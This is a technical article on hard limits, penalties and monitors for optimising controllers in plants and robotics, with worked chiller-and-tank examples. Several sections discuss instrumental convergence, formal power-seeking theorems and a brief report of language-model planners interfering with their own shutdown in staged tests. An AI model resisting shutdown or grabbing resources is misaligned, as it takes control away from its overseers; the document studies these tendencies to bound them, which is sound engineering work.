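# Hard limits and monitors for optimising controllers in industry and robotics

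## Optimising controllers and the sub-goals they can pick up

An optimising controller is a program that chooses control actions by minimising a cost or maximising a score, usually over a predicted period. Companies use these controllers in refineries to hold units near their most profitable operating point, in buildings to decide when to run chillers and charge storage, and in robots to plan motion. Engineers supply the cost and the limits, but the controller can also pick up unplanned sub-goals, which are intermediate aims that nobody wrote down, such as keeping a tank full, because they lower the cost. Most are harmless, and many are the reason companies buy an optimiser, but some tie up stock or capacity that other people were counting on. To limit these sub-goals, an engineer needs to know where in the plant the optimiser sits, what it calculates and what it can act on.

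### The layers of a plant

Industrial control is layered, with slow decisions above fast ones. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes four tiers. The lowest consists of field devices, which include sensors that measure temperatures, flows and pressures, and the valves and other actuators that change them. The next tier is regulatory control, made up of simple feedback loops that each control one variable. A typical loop compares a measured level with its set-point, the value it should hold, and moves one valve to reduce the difference. The usual device is the PID controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The two upper tiers, advanced process control and production control, coordinate many variables.

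Optimisers normally belong to those upper tiers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a common arrangement. A real-time optimisation program calculates the steady operating point that would bring the most profit or yield. A supervisory controller below it steers the plant towards that point, and the regulatory loops carry out the controller's commands within seconds. The optimiser therefore rarely moves a valve itself but sends set-points to the loops that do, and what it can affect depends on which set-points the engineers let it change. A robot has much the same structure, with a motion planner above the joint controllers and the motors below them.

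In chemical plants and refineries, operators supervise the process and issue commands under written regulations but do not control it directly, according to *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026). This applies to highly automated sites, and many plants are different. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* describe real-time optimisation as rare in industry and manual control as still common.

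A safety system runs alongside all these layers, with its own sensors, logic and valves, and stops the plant when a measurement passes a danger limit. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. They keep the safety system separate from the optimiser so that a bad plan or a software fault cannot disable it.

### Objective, constraint and horizon

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control, set out the general problem in three parts: a description of how the system moves, an objective to minimise, and constraints on states and inputs. For a controller that looks $N$ steps ahead, the problem takes this form:

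$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \quad g(x_k,u_k)\le 0$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$ (temperatures, levels, the charge in a store) and $u_k$ is the action at that step. The function $\ell$ gives the cost of one step, and the objective is the sum of those costs. The function $f$ is the model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. The function $g$ expresses the constraints. A plan that makes any part of $g$ positive breaks a bound, and the solver must reject it however low its sum is. The number $N$ is the horizon, and whatever happens after step $N$ adds nothing to the sum.

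Model predictive control, or MPC, solves this problem repeatedly. It starts from the latest measurements, finds the permitted plan that best meets its objective, applies only the first action, and then solves again with the planning window moved one step forward. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) describes a plan to use MPC in a small energy plant, keeping a rule-based controller that can run the plant alone if the optimal control fails. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, dates MPC's industrial use to the mid-1970s and its spread through refining and petrochemicals to the end of the 1980s, with slower uptake elsewhere than its supporters had expected.

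A hypothetical chiller cools an office building and can also charge a tank of cold water that holds 1,000 kWh of cooling. Each kWh of electricity yields 4 kWh of cooling. Electricity costs 10 cents per kWh from ten at night until eight in the morning and 30 cents for the rest of the day, so a kWh of cooling costs 2.5 cents at night and 7.5 cents by day. The tank loses a tenth of its charge before the afternoon, so filling it overnight costs \$25 and replaces 900 kWh of daytime cooling that would have cost \$67.50. The controller's objective contains only the electricity bill. With a 24-hour horizon and a hot day in the forecast, the cheapest plan fills the tank overnight, even though nobody wrote "keep the tank full in the morning" into the objective.

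If the horizon is shortened to four hours, the controller's plan at 1 a.m. extends only to 5 a.m., well before the expensive hours begin. Storing costs money and saves none within those four hours, so the cheapest plan leaves the tank empty. Storing starts to pay only after 4 a.m., when more than half of the cheap hours have passed. The sub-goal has mostly disappeared, although the plant, prices and objective are unchanged.

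Published work on storage shows the same dependence. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) describes an example with a small, efficient battery and a large, less efficient one. A standard MPC with a one-day horizon almost never charged the large battery, because the small one was the better choice within a single day. In *An optimal home energy management system for modulating heat pumps* (2020), a controller planned 24 hours ahead and carried out the whole plan before making a new one. Its stores were empty at the end of every run. Planning 36 hours ahead eased the problem, as did keeping the 24-hour forecast but replanning every six hours.

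An optimiser with a short planning window runs stores down because, as *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids* (2026) points out, energy left in a battery at the end of the window is free energy that the plan failed to use. Designers therefore often add a condition on the final state, such as a required battery charge. *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC* (2026) compares runs with and without such a condition, and only the runs without it depleted their storage. The condition also allowed a horizon about a hundred times shorter with the same performance. Storage engineers have to worry about depletion as well as "resource-seeking", the taking or holding of more than the task was meant to use.

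### Why different aims lead to the same means

The general argument about sub-goals comes from outside control engineering. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot that plays chess. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) summarises the argument. The programmer never mentions survival or greed, but a robot that has been switched off plays no more games, so by its own measure being switched off scores very badly, and actions that prevent it score well. Acquiring energy, matter, space and time also scores well, because they help with almost any goal.

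Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. His point applies well to controllers, since a controller can keep a tank full of cold water without feeling any urge to do so.

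Bostrom was writing about superintelligent machines, but the conditions he attached to his arguments also apply to simpler machines. His argument that an agent has reason to preserve itself assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. His argument that it has reason to acquire resources is weaker when resources are hard to get or use, and he allowed that agents without easy ways to do so may often find it not worth the effort.

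Researchers dispute how far the thesis holds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would lean towards if its desires were picked at random. He found only partial support for the thesis, including a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. Later formal work on power-seeking makes parts of the thesis precise for simple decision problems.

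An engineer can check the conditions for a particular plant one at a time, without settling the general question. In the tank illustration, the objective covers the whole day, the model includes stored cold, the chiller can add to it, and the saving exceeds the cost. All the conditions hold, so the tank fills, and the solver needs only arithmetic to reach that plan. Forecast demand limits how much it stores. If the forecast is for only 600 kWh of daytime cooling, the cheapest plan stores about 670 kWh, which allows for losses.

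The basic chiller controller does not, however, pick up self-preservation as a sub-goal. Every plan it compares in the formula above lists actions all the way to the horizon, so the controller stays on in all of them and never scores the outcome of being switched off. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it therefore gains nothing in its calculations from keeping a technician away from the switch.

That changes once designers give the model a variable for whether a machine is running and add a penalty for restarting it. Plans that avoid stops then start to score better. Such variables are routine in engineering. The microgrid controller in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids*, for example, includes the on/off mode of each generator in its plans. Owners usually want to avoid needless stops, but a problem arises if the plan that scores best delays a stop the plant needs.

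### What control engineers call it

Control engineers rarely use the language of goals. They talk about inventory, the amount of material or energy held in the plant; saturation, when an actuator has reached the end of its range; and nuisance trips, shutdowns without any real danger. Above all, they talk about active constraints. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines these as limits at which the plant should be kept for the best steady operation. Running the plant at such a limit is called "riding" the constraint, and the margin engineers leave for safety is called the back-off.

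One of his cases follows oil and gas from a well into a separator. The operator requests a certain opening of the feed valve. If that would bring the well below 170 bar, which may damage the reservoir, a pressure controller overrides the request and limits the opening. A compressor normally keeps the separator at 70 bar. Once the compressor reaches full speed, it can't stop the pressure from rising further, and at 71 bar a second controller starts to reduce the feed. An operator who wants maximum production can request an infinite valve opening, so that the feed increases until the plant reaches its first limit.

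Skogestad regards this as correct operation, though a reader of Omohundro might see a machine grabbing all the throughput it can. He finds even the word "override" a little misleading for a controller that is doing the optimal thing. He also builds the whole scheme from simple loops and selectors, with no online optimiser. Pressing against a limit is therefore weak evidence of an unplanned sub-goal, since operating at the limit may simply be most profitable. It is more useful to ask whether someone chose that limit knowing the plant would routinely operate at it.

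Control engineers themselves link short horizons to empty stores, and optimal operation to active constraints. Describing a full tank as resource-seeking, or an avoided trip as self-protective, is an interpretation that applies Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument to ordinary plant behaviour. This interpretation is useful when it identifies a variable that somebody should bound, but misleading if it suggests that a cost function is scheming.

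### Where a sub-goal comes from

If the tank in the illustration never drops below a tenth of its capacity, one possible reason is that an engineer specified that reserve. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Central HVAC Plants* (2020) reports a similar real case, a central heating and cooling plant with thermal storage. A model predictive controller that treated its forecast as certain planned to use the full storage capacity at every step. When the actual loads differed from the forecast, it ran into its limits and had to change its plan, which raised the plant's demand charges, the fees a utility levies on peak power draw. Holding back a 10% buffer gave the lowest cost, since larger buffers left too little usable storage. The reserve in that plant is a designed aim, recorded in the configuration.

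The tendency to plan to use the whole tank, by contrast, was a side effect of the prices, the model and the assumption of a perfect forecast. No one asked for it. Side effects of a fixed objective and model can surprise people, but an engineer can trace them by changing one price or lengthening the horizon, solving again and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

Learning removes much of that trail. In model-free reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator or on the real system and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the designer has to supply little more than the reward and a definition of states and actions, and the method has no intrinsic guarantees. If a controller trained this way keeps a tenth of the tank in reserve, the reason lies somewhere in its trained parameters. The reserve might be a sensible hedge against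 bad forecasts, or it might result from a quirk of the simulator. Learned parts can appear at more than one level of the plant. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* mentions learned set-points in place of real-time optimisation and learned feedback laws in place of MPC.

Planners built on language models widen the range further because they choose their own steps, using tools such as files, email and program code. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews staged tests in which some of these models interfered with their own shutdown. It attributes the behaviour to the combination of goal, environment and available actions, not to an inner will to exist.

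A fixed optimiser is easier to bound because its plans can target only what its model and actuators represent. If stored cold is a state and chiller power is an action, the solver can find a plan that builds up excess stored cold. It cannot find a plan that targets the building's electricity contract, the technician's rota or the controller's own power supply if none of these appears in $x$, $u$ or $f$. The list of variables is therefore also a list of candidate sub-goals, and in most plants it is short enough to read in an afternoon.

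The bound covers what the optimiser can aim at, but its actions may still affect things outside the model. If the chiller shares a transformer with car chargers that the model leaves out, a plan that runs the chiller at full power all night can leave the chargers short of capacity. Only a limit on the chiller's power draw will prevent this. The list also changes whenever somebody edits the model. An engineer who adds a restart penalty to protect the compressor, for example, gives the controller a new reason to avoid stops.

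## Finding the sub-goals an objective will produce

An optimiser's variables show where unplanned sub-goals could arise, and its prices and limits determine which ones do. An engineer can identify these sub-goals before the controller runs. The first step is to list what the controller can store, draw, delay or switch off, and check whether more of each would lower the cost function. The solver's output then shows how much each limit raises that function's value, and test runs with limits removed show how the plan would change. Finally, hazard analysis covers what the model leaves out.

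### A plan that spends its stock

The chiller illustration needs a larger plant here, with cooling measured by the electricity needed to produce it. The building requires 1 MW of cooling for 24 hours, starting at 22:00. Power costs £40 per MWh for the first 8 hours and £120 for the other 16. The tank holds 8 MWh, starts with 4 MWh and loses nothing. The chiller can draw up to 3 MW from a feeder, a supply cable shared with other users.

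The controller can store cold water, draw power, choose when to charge the tank and, if the temperature limits are loose, cool the building less. Having more cold in the tank at 06:00 lowers the cost, because each MWh bought at £40 replaces one bought at £120, but cold left over at the end of the plan saves nothing. Extra chiller power helps only if the tank could not otherwise fill in time, while supplying less cooling saves money at any hour. Before running the solver, the engineer can therefore expect a plan that fills the tank by morning, empties it by evening and under-cools the building if the temperature limits allow it.

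The cheapest plan is to buy 12 MWh at night for £480, using 8 MWh to cool the building and 4 MWh to fill the tank. During the day the tank supplies 8 MWh and the chiller uses another 8 MWh, which costs £960. The total is £1,440, and the tank is empty at 22:00. If the engineer requires the tank to end with the 4 MWh it started with, the chiller must use 12 MWh during the day and the total rises to £1,920.

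The first plan's apparent saving of £480 therefore comes entirely from using up 4 MWh that was in the tank at the start, which can happen only once. Buying the stock back the next night would cost £160, and a day that begins and ends with an empty tank costs £1,600. The lasting difference between an empty tank and a half-full one every evening is £320 a day. That may be a fair price for four hours of cooling if the chiller fails at 22:00, or it may be a waste, but the objective does not account for chiller failures, so the plan always empties the tank.

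### Reading the multipliers

Solvers for problems like this one can report a multiplier for each limit, which is the rate at which the lowest possible cost falls as the limit is relaxed. If $J^*(b)$ is the lowest cost when a limit stands at $b$, the multiplier is

$$\mu = -\frac{dJ^*}{db}$$

Economists call the multiplier on a limit its shadow price. In *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?*, Faulwasser and Zanon (2020) give the standard method, which is to add each limit, weighted by its multiplier, to the cost function and then look for a point where no small change brings an improvement. A limit that the plan does not reach has a multiplier of zero.

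For the £1,440 plan, the multipliers are easy to work out by hand:

| Limit | Saving from relaxing it | Sub-goal to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tank holds at most 8 MWh | £80 per MWh | Fill the tank before 06:00 |
| Tank cannot go below empty | £120 per MWh | Run the stock down by 22:00 |
| Daytime cooling must meet the load | £120 per MWh | Under-cool the building by day |
| Night cooling must meet the load | £40 per MWh | Under-cool the building at night |
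| Chiller draws at most 3 MW | £0 | None that the cost would reward |

The gain from breaking the limit at the bottom of the tank is 50% larger than the gain from breaking the one at the top, where an engineer worried about hoarding would look first. The table also shows how much the plan depends on the cooling requirement. If someone later replaces that requirement with a soft constraint, which the plan may break for a set penalty, and the penalty is below £120 per MWh, the cheapest plan will leave the building warm during the day.

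Multipliers are rates for small changes, so they are a weak diagnostic for large ones. Faulwasser and Zanon also have to assume that the multiplier they rely on is unique, an assumption that fails when several limits overlap. A problem with on/off decisions, such as whether to start a second chiller, has no multipliers of this simple kind, so the engineer has to move the limit, solve again and compare the two costs.

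### Running the optimiser with limits removed

Solving again is worthwhile in any case, because it shows where a sub-goal stops. With no limit on the tank's capacity, the plan stores 16 MWh by 06:00, enough for the whole day, and the bill falls to £800. Although storage is now free, the plan stores no more than this because a seventeenth MWh would not be needed before 22:00. The multiplier stays at £80 up to 16 MWh and then drops to zero. Demand limits this kind of resource-seeking, and an engineer can calculate that limit.

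Engineers should remove from the model only the limits that somebody chose, such as capacities, caps and reserves, and keep those set by physics. If the model allows the tank to hold a negative amount of water, for example, the plan cools the building all day with water that does not exist.

Removing the chiller's power limit, by contrast, doesn't change the cost, as its multiplier of zero predicts, but it can change the plan a great deal. The price is the same for every hour of the night, so the solver may return any schedule that cools the building and fills the tank by 06:00. One such schedule draws 5 MW in the first hour, 1 MW for the building and 4 MW to fill the tank, and then 1 MW for the other seven hours. With the 3 MW limit in place, it may still draw 3 MW for two hours and 1 MW for the rest of the night. A multiplier of zero means that a slightly tighter limit wouldn't raise the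 cost, not that the controller will leave the resource alone.

Suppose the feeder can carry 4 MW and also supplies a row of vehicle chargers. When the chiller draws 3 MW, the chargers have 1 MW left. Capping the chiller at 2 MW leaves them at least 2 MW, and the cooling bill is still £1,440 because the chiller can draw 16 MWh overnight and needs only 12. The cap adds nothing to the bill even when the tank starts the night empty and the chiller needs exactly 16 MWh. On such a night, each further 0.1 MW off the cap would push 0.8 MWh into the expensive hours and add £64 to the bill. The 2 MW cap also leaves no slack on those nights, so if a fault stops the chiller for an hour, the tank will not be full by morning.

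### What re-planning changes

A model predictive controller carries out only the first step of each plan, so the end of a plan may never happen. In the illustration, the plan made at 22:00 ends with an empty tank just as cheap power returns. Hourly re-planning does not change that, because stock left over at 22:00 would only replace power bought at £40. The tank fills again overnight and the plant settles at £1,600 a day.

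A plan made at 06:00 also ends with an empty tank, but it ends at the start of the expensive hours. A controller that carried out each whole plan before making the next would start every later day with nothing stored and never charge the tank, at a cost of £2,240 a day. A controller that re-plans every hour does charge the tank, because by 22:00 its planning window covers all 16 expensive hours of the next day.

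With a six-hour window, re-planning no longer helps enough. At 22:00 the plan runs only to 04:00, so the controller uses the opening 4 MWh to replace power at £40, the worst possible use of it. At 05:00, the last cheap hour, the window includes only five expensive hours, so the tank never holds more than 5 MWh at 06:00. The daily cost is then at least £1,840. A 5 MWh capacity limit is a better way to stop a controller from hoarding than a shorter window, because it would have the same effect on the morning stock at the same cost and anyone reading the configuration could see it.

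*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (Melhani, Grüne and colleagues, 2026) shows this end-of-horizon effect in a simulated epidemic, not an industrial plant. The controller used economic MPC, which minimises a running cost such as money instead of the distance from a set-point. Each day it chose how much social contact to allow and how fast to vaccinate. The cost counted lost economic activity, deaths, overfull hospitals, vaccination and abrupt changes of policy, with no condition on the final state. Although the weights put the economy first, the lowest-cost strategy was a long lockdown followed by gradual reopening, which nobody had specified.

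Melhani and colleagues then compared single plans of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days from the same starting point. The plans matched at first, holding contact at its lower bound. Near its last day, each plan reopened the economy too early, because its total cost did not include infections after that day. They call this a "greedy exit". Yet when the controller re-planned daily, planning windows of 7 to 70 days gave total costs within 0.15% of one another over 149 simulated days.

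That figure depends partly on the scenario. The simulation began with 22,822 people in hospital, close to the 25,000 at which the penalty started, so even a one-week window included the approaching penalty. In the chiller plant, a six-hour window doesn't reach the expensive hours for much of the night, and using it raises the bill by at least 15%. Faulwasser and Zanon explain that economic MPC without an end condition is guaranteed only to bring the plant near its best steady state, even when the window is long enough, and that a short window can leave the plant quite far from it. Designers can correct this by adding an end condition or a price on the final stock, but either would also change the sub-goals in the table.

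An engineer should check records of both the controller's plans and the actions it carried out. A plan that empties a tank at the end of the planning horizon may be harmless if the controller always re-plans in time, but the plant could empty the tank if communications fail and it follows the last plan it received.

### Hazards outside the model

The steps so far use the optimiser's own model, which in the illustration contains one tank level, one chiller and a tariff. To cover the rest of the plant, engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a server room overheating. They draw the control structure, showing who or what sends each command and what feedback they receive. Then they check each command for "unsafe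 control actions", meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances.

STPA lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command when the plant needs it, or give one when it would do harm. It may give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. If a command lasts for some time, the controller may stop it too soon or continue it too long. Analysts then work out what could cause each case, including faulty sensors, wrong models and conflicting commands from people.

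If the controller does not charge the tank on the night before chiller maintenance, the building has no reserve in the morning. If it charges the tank while the vehicle chargers are busy, the feeder may overload and cut off everyone. If the chiller starts before the pump has established a flow of water, the water inside the chiller may freeze. If a stuck temperature sensor lets charging continue after the tank is full, water that is already cold returns to the chiller and may freeze there. None of these cases has a multiplier, because the model does not include the maintenance rota, the chargers, the pump sequence or the sensor fault.

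The analysts can turn each finding into a requirement, such as "the tank must hold 4 MWh at 06:00 before planned maintenance", and decide whether the optimiser, a separate check or a trip should enforce it. STPA doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is, and its results depend on people who know the plant. The multipliers help to rank what it finds. An empty tank at 22:00 would be one hazard among dozens in an STPA table, but the £120 multiplier shows that the controller will empty the tank by then every day.

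### General theorems and one known objective

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument does not hold for every objective, so an engineer has to do the arithmetic rather than assume that an optimiser will hoard and resist being stopped. Two pieces of formal work help to show this.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results about Markov decision processes. These are models in which the present state and action fix the odds of the next state, and the theorems require a finite number of states and actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state $s$ as

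$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. The expectation averages over a range of reward functions, and subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for starting in $s$. A state has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

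Turner and colleagues' main theorem covers policies that maximise average reward over the long run. It compares two sets of long-run behaviours that the agent could settle into. Optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set if it contains a copy of the smaller one, after some relabelling of states, and if neither set shares states with any other long-run behaviour that could be optimal. A machine that has shut down for good has only one long-run behaviour, staying off, so optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown if a running machine could settle into several other states. A companion result applies at every discount rate $\gamma$, but they describe the symmetries it needs as hard to satisfy.

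Here, "tend" refers to how often an outcome is best when the numbers in any reward function are reassigned among the states in every possible way. Suppose a machine can settle into being off or into one of three running states, each of the four with a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and "off" gets the highest in six of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18, or three-quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that the share is at least three-quarters in the small example environment that Turner and colleagues used, where their earlier result guaranteed at least half.

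The count gives every reassignment equal weight. One assignment of the same numbers might reward a tank that is exactly a third full and ignore the tariff, and it would count as much as the chiller's electricity bill. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments are more likely than others, since designers try to specify good rewards. Their theorems hold for any reward function the engineer starts from, but they do not show whether that function belongs to the majority.

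The paper's results also apply only loosely to a plant controller. The controller optimises over a 24-hour window rather than a long-run average, and real plants have continuous states and faulty measurements. The claim most relevant to the tank, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, is a conjecture in the paper, not a theorem. An action that leads to a state with more power, as the paper defines it, is not always optimal. In one example, the action leading to the more powerful state, with a power of 3/4 against 2/3, was optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

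In Gallow's analysis, the randomly chosen desires cover a wider range of goals, because the agent may care about how an outcome came about, including its own choices, as well as the outcome itself. Given any two actions in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. The bias towards leaving less to chance appears only with three or more actions, and it is small. In his sample case, the agent chooses the action that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time and the other two about 33% and 29%. He also finds a bias towards choices that lead to further choices, similar to the result of Turner and colleagues.

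Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this bias does not amount to self-preservation. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which carries a one-in-six chance of death and leads to the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with pulling the trigger than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger. Turner and colleagues get shutdown avoidance because staying on leaves more options open in their environments, whereas in Gallow's game the risky choice does. He concludes that random desires give no better than even odds for survival or for acquiring resources. Even for plans that gather power, he sees two opposing biases, since such plans are more numerous but leave more to chance. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea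 which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

Part of the disagreement is about what an agent can care about, and on this point an engineered controller is closer to Turner and colleagues' picture. The chiller's objective counts only electricity, so it scores any two routes to the same bill equally. But the engineer can also read the actual objective, so there is no need to consider random goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. For example, a full tank provides more cold to use, while a half-empty one has more room to store it, and which is worth more depends on the tariff.

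Gallow's most useful point for an engineer is that something can help with a goal without being worth pursuing. He remarks that being a billionaire would help with most of his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it because of the time it would take. Likewise, a second tank would lower the chiller's bill, but the controller has no way to buy one. The multiplier measures what more capacity would be worth, but engineers need the full plan to tell whether the controller can get it and what that would take. Clark (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Veto Variable*, argues that if a goal needs a period of continued operation, an early shutdown lowers the score for that goal by definition, whatever other goals would favour. How much the score falls, and whether the controller can do anything about the shutdown, depends on the plant.

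The theorems are more useful when the objective is uncertain, for instance because a program learned it from data or because several teams will edit it over the years. No single calculation then covers every version of the objective, so the structure of the plant is a better guide. Turner and colleagues single out choices where one action permanently closes off more possibilities than the other. In a cooling plant, locking out a chiller until a technician resets it comes close to such a choice, as does draining the tank before a long outage. An engineer can list these commands without knowing the final objective and put limits on them first.

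## Writing limits into the optimiser

An engineer who knows which sub-goals an objective will produce can limit them with constraints in the optimisation problem. These constraints are hard limits, so the optimiser cannot break them however much it would save by doing so. The common limits take four forms. The table gives sample values for the chiller example, where $u_k$ is the chiller's power in hour $k$, $x_k$ is the cooling stored in the tank, and $d_k$ is 1 if the compressor starts in that hour and 0 otherwise.

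| Limit on | Written as | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| An actuator | $0 \le u_k \le 2$ MW | The feeder shared with the vehicle chargers |
| A rate of change | $-1 \le u_k-u_{k-1} \le 1$ MW | The compressor, from sudden changes of load |
| A state | $0 \le x_k \le 8$ MWh | The tank, or a reserve held in it |
| A total over time | $\sum_{k=1}^{24} d_k \le 3$ starts | The compressor, from wear |

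Actuator limits are the easiest to satisfy, since the optimiser chooses $u_k$ directly and can always choose a permitted value. For a rate limit, the model must include the previous command as an extra state, but repeating that command always satisfies the limit. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) gives rate limits as an example of state constraints that can stay hard without making the problem infeasible.

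Limits on physical states are harder to keep. The optimiser influences the tank level or the room temperature only through the plant, and weather, faults and people also affect them. The solver also checks these limits only at its time steps. *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* (2023) points out that the real path may break a limit between two steps that both satisfy it. For example, a controller that checks the room temperature only on the hour can let the room get too warm at half past.

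### When no plan is allowed

Suppose the engineer sets a hard floor of 4 MWh in the tank at all hours, and the chiller then stops for two hours while the tank is at exactly that level. The building takes 1 MWh an hour, so the tank falls to 2 MWh. When the chiller restarts, its 2 MW cap means the tank can rise by at most 1 MWh in the next hour, to 3 MWh. Every possible plan therefore breaks the floor in its first step, and the solver returns no command.

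For this reason *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration* advises against hard limits on states in nonlinear MPC. The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra quantity $s$ that measures how far the plan breaks the limit and adds a penalty to the cost. For a reserve of 4 MWh at 22:00, the softened problem is

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; J(u)+\rho s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{22:00}\ge 4-s, \quad s\ge 0$$

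where $J(u)$ is the electricity bill and $\rho$ is the price of each missing MWh. This limit can no longer leave the solver without a plan, because a large enough $s$ always satisfies it. *Flexible development and evaluation of machine-learning-supported optimal control and estimation methods* (2022), which describes a software toolbox for such controllers, gives two further reasons for softening limits: hard ones can make control too cautious, and soft ones can speed up the calculation.

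### What the penalty has to cost

An optimiser will break a soft limit when doing so saves more than the penalty. In the plan made at 22:00, draining the 4 MWh reserve by the following evening saves £480. If the penalty rate $\rho$ is £100 per MWh, the penalty is £400, so the optimiser breaks the floor for a net saving of £80. At £130 per MWh, the penalty is £520, and the optimiser keeps the reserve. The threshold is the multiplier on the reserve, £120 per MWh, which is the cost of keeping each MWh.

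Control engineers call a penalty exact if the controller keeps the limit whenever it can. For a linear penalty, the weight must exceed the limit's multipliers, a condition that *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) takes from Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000). With many limits over many steps, each limit's weight must be compared with its largest multiplier at any step. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states that a weight equal to that multiplier is enough to keep the hard-limited plan among the best ones. Other plans may be equally good, however. At exactly £120, draining the tank's reserve has the same total cost as keeping it, so the optimiser may do either.

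Squared penalties are common but do not have this property. The toolbox in *Flexible development and evaluation* squares its slacks, and *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration* proposes a squared penalty because it suits the solver. Squaring makes the penalty for a small violation tiny, so some violation nearly always saves more than it is penalised. At £30 per MWh squared, draining the whole reserve would incur a £480 penalty, exactly what it saves. The optimiser drains 2 MWh, which saves £240 for a £120 penalty. At twenty times that weight, it still leaves the reserve 0.1 MWh short.

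The multiplier also changes with the power price and with the time at which the controller makes the plan. If the supplier raises the daytime price to £150, draining the reserve saves £600 in the 22:00 plan and the £130 penalty is too low. A plan made at 06:00 runs through the following night, when any cold left at 22:00 can replace power at £40, so draining saves only £80 per MWh. With hourly re-planning, a £100 penalty would therefore protect the reserve. It would fail if communications broke down at 22:00 and the plant followed its last plan, so the engineer should set the slack penalty above the highest multiplier that any plan could produce.

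*From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* describes a controller that has to keep agents inside road boundaries and away from one another. A trained network chooses the cost weights, but the weights on the tracking cost must always sum to one. This keeps the multipliers bounded, so a fixed slack penalty stays above them in practice. An engineer working with a tariff could do something similar by basing the slack penalty on the highest price in the contract.

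A very large penalty for breaking a limit isn't a safe default, though. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows with an example that a large linear penalty can be harmful. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) notes that large squared penalties can worsen the stability of existing soft-constrained designs.

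Prices also determine which limit the optimiser breaks first. Suppose it prices under-cooling the building at £500 per MWh and a shortfall in the reserve at £5,000 per MWh, and the chiller fails at 18:00 with 4 MWh in the tank. The optimiser lets the building warm up and protects the reserve, even though the owner was paying for that reserve in case the chiller failed. If the shortfall were priced at £130 per MWh, the optimiser would use the tank. Making the reserve a hard limit would be worse than pricing a shortfall at £5,000, because the optimiser could not use the reserve however high the price of under-cooling.

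The toolbox in *Flexible development and evaluation* also allows a maximum on each slack, so that a reserve could fall from 4 to 2 MWh with a penalty, but no further. Because that outer limit is hard, the optimisation problem can again have no solution.

### A solution now and a solution an hour later

A controller can have a valid plan at one hour and no valid plan an hour later, even when nothing goes wrong. On a hot day the building needs 1 MW of cooling until 14:00 and 3 MW from then until 18:00. The chiller is capped at 2 MW, so the tank must hold 4 MWh at 14:00. The tank is empty at 10:00 and can gain at most 1 MWh an hour until 14:00. The controller looks six hours ahead. Power costs the same all day, so nothing in the controller's objective rewards charging early, and we suppose it charges as late as it can.

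At 10:00 the plan runs to 16:00 and includes two hot hours, so the tank needs 2 MWh and charging can wait until noon. At 11:00 the plan includes three hot hours, so the tank needs 3 MWh by 14:00 and charging starts at once. At 12:00 the plan includes all four hot hours, but the tank holds 1 MWh and can gain only 2 MWh more, so no plan satisfies the limits.

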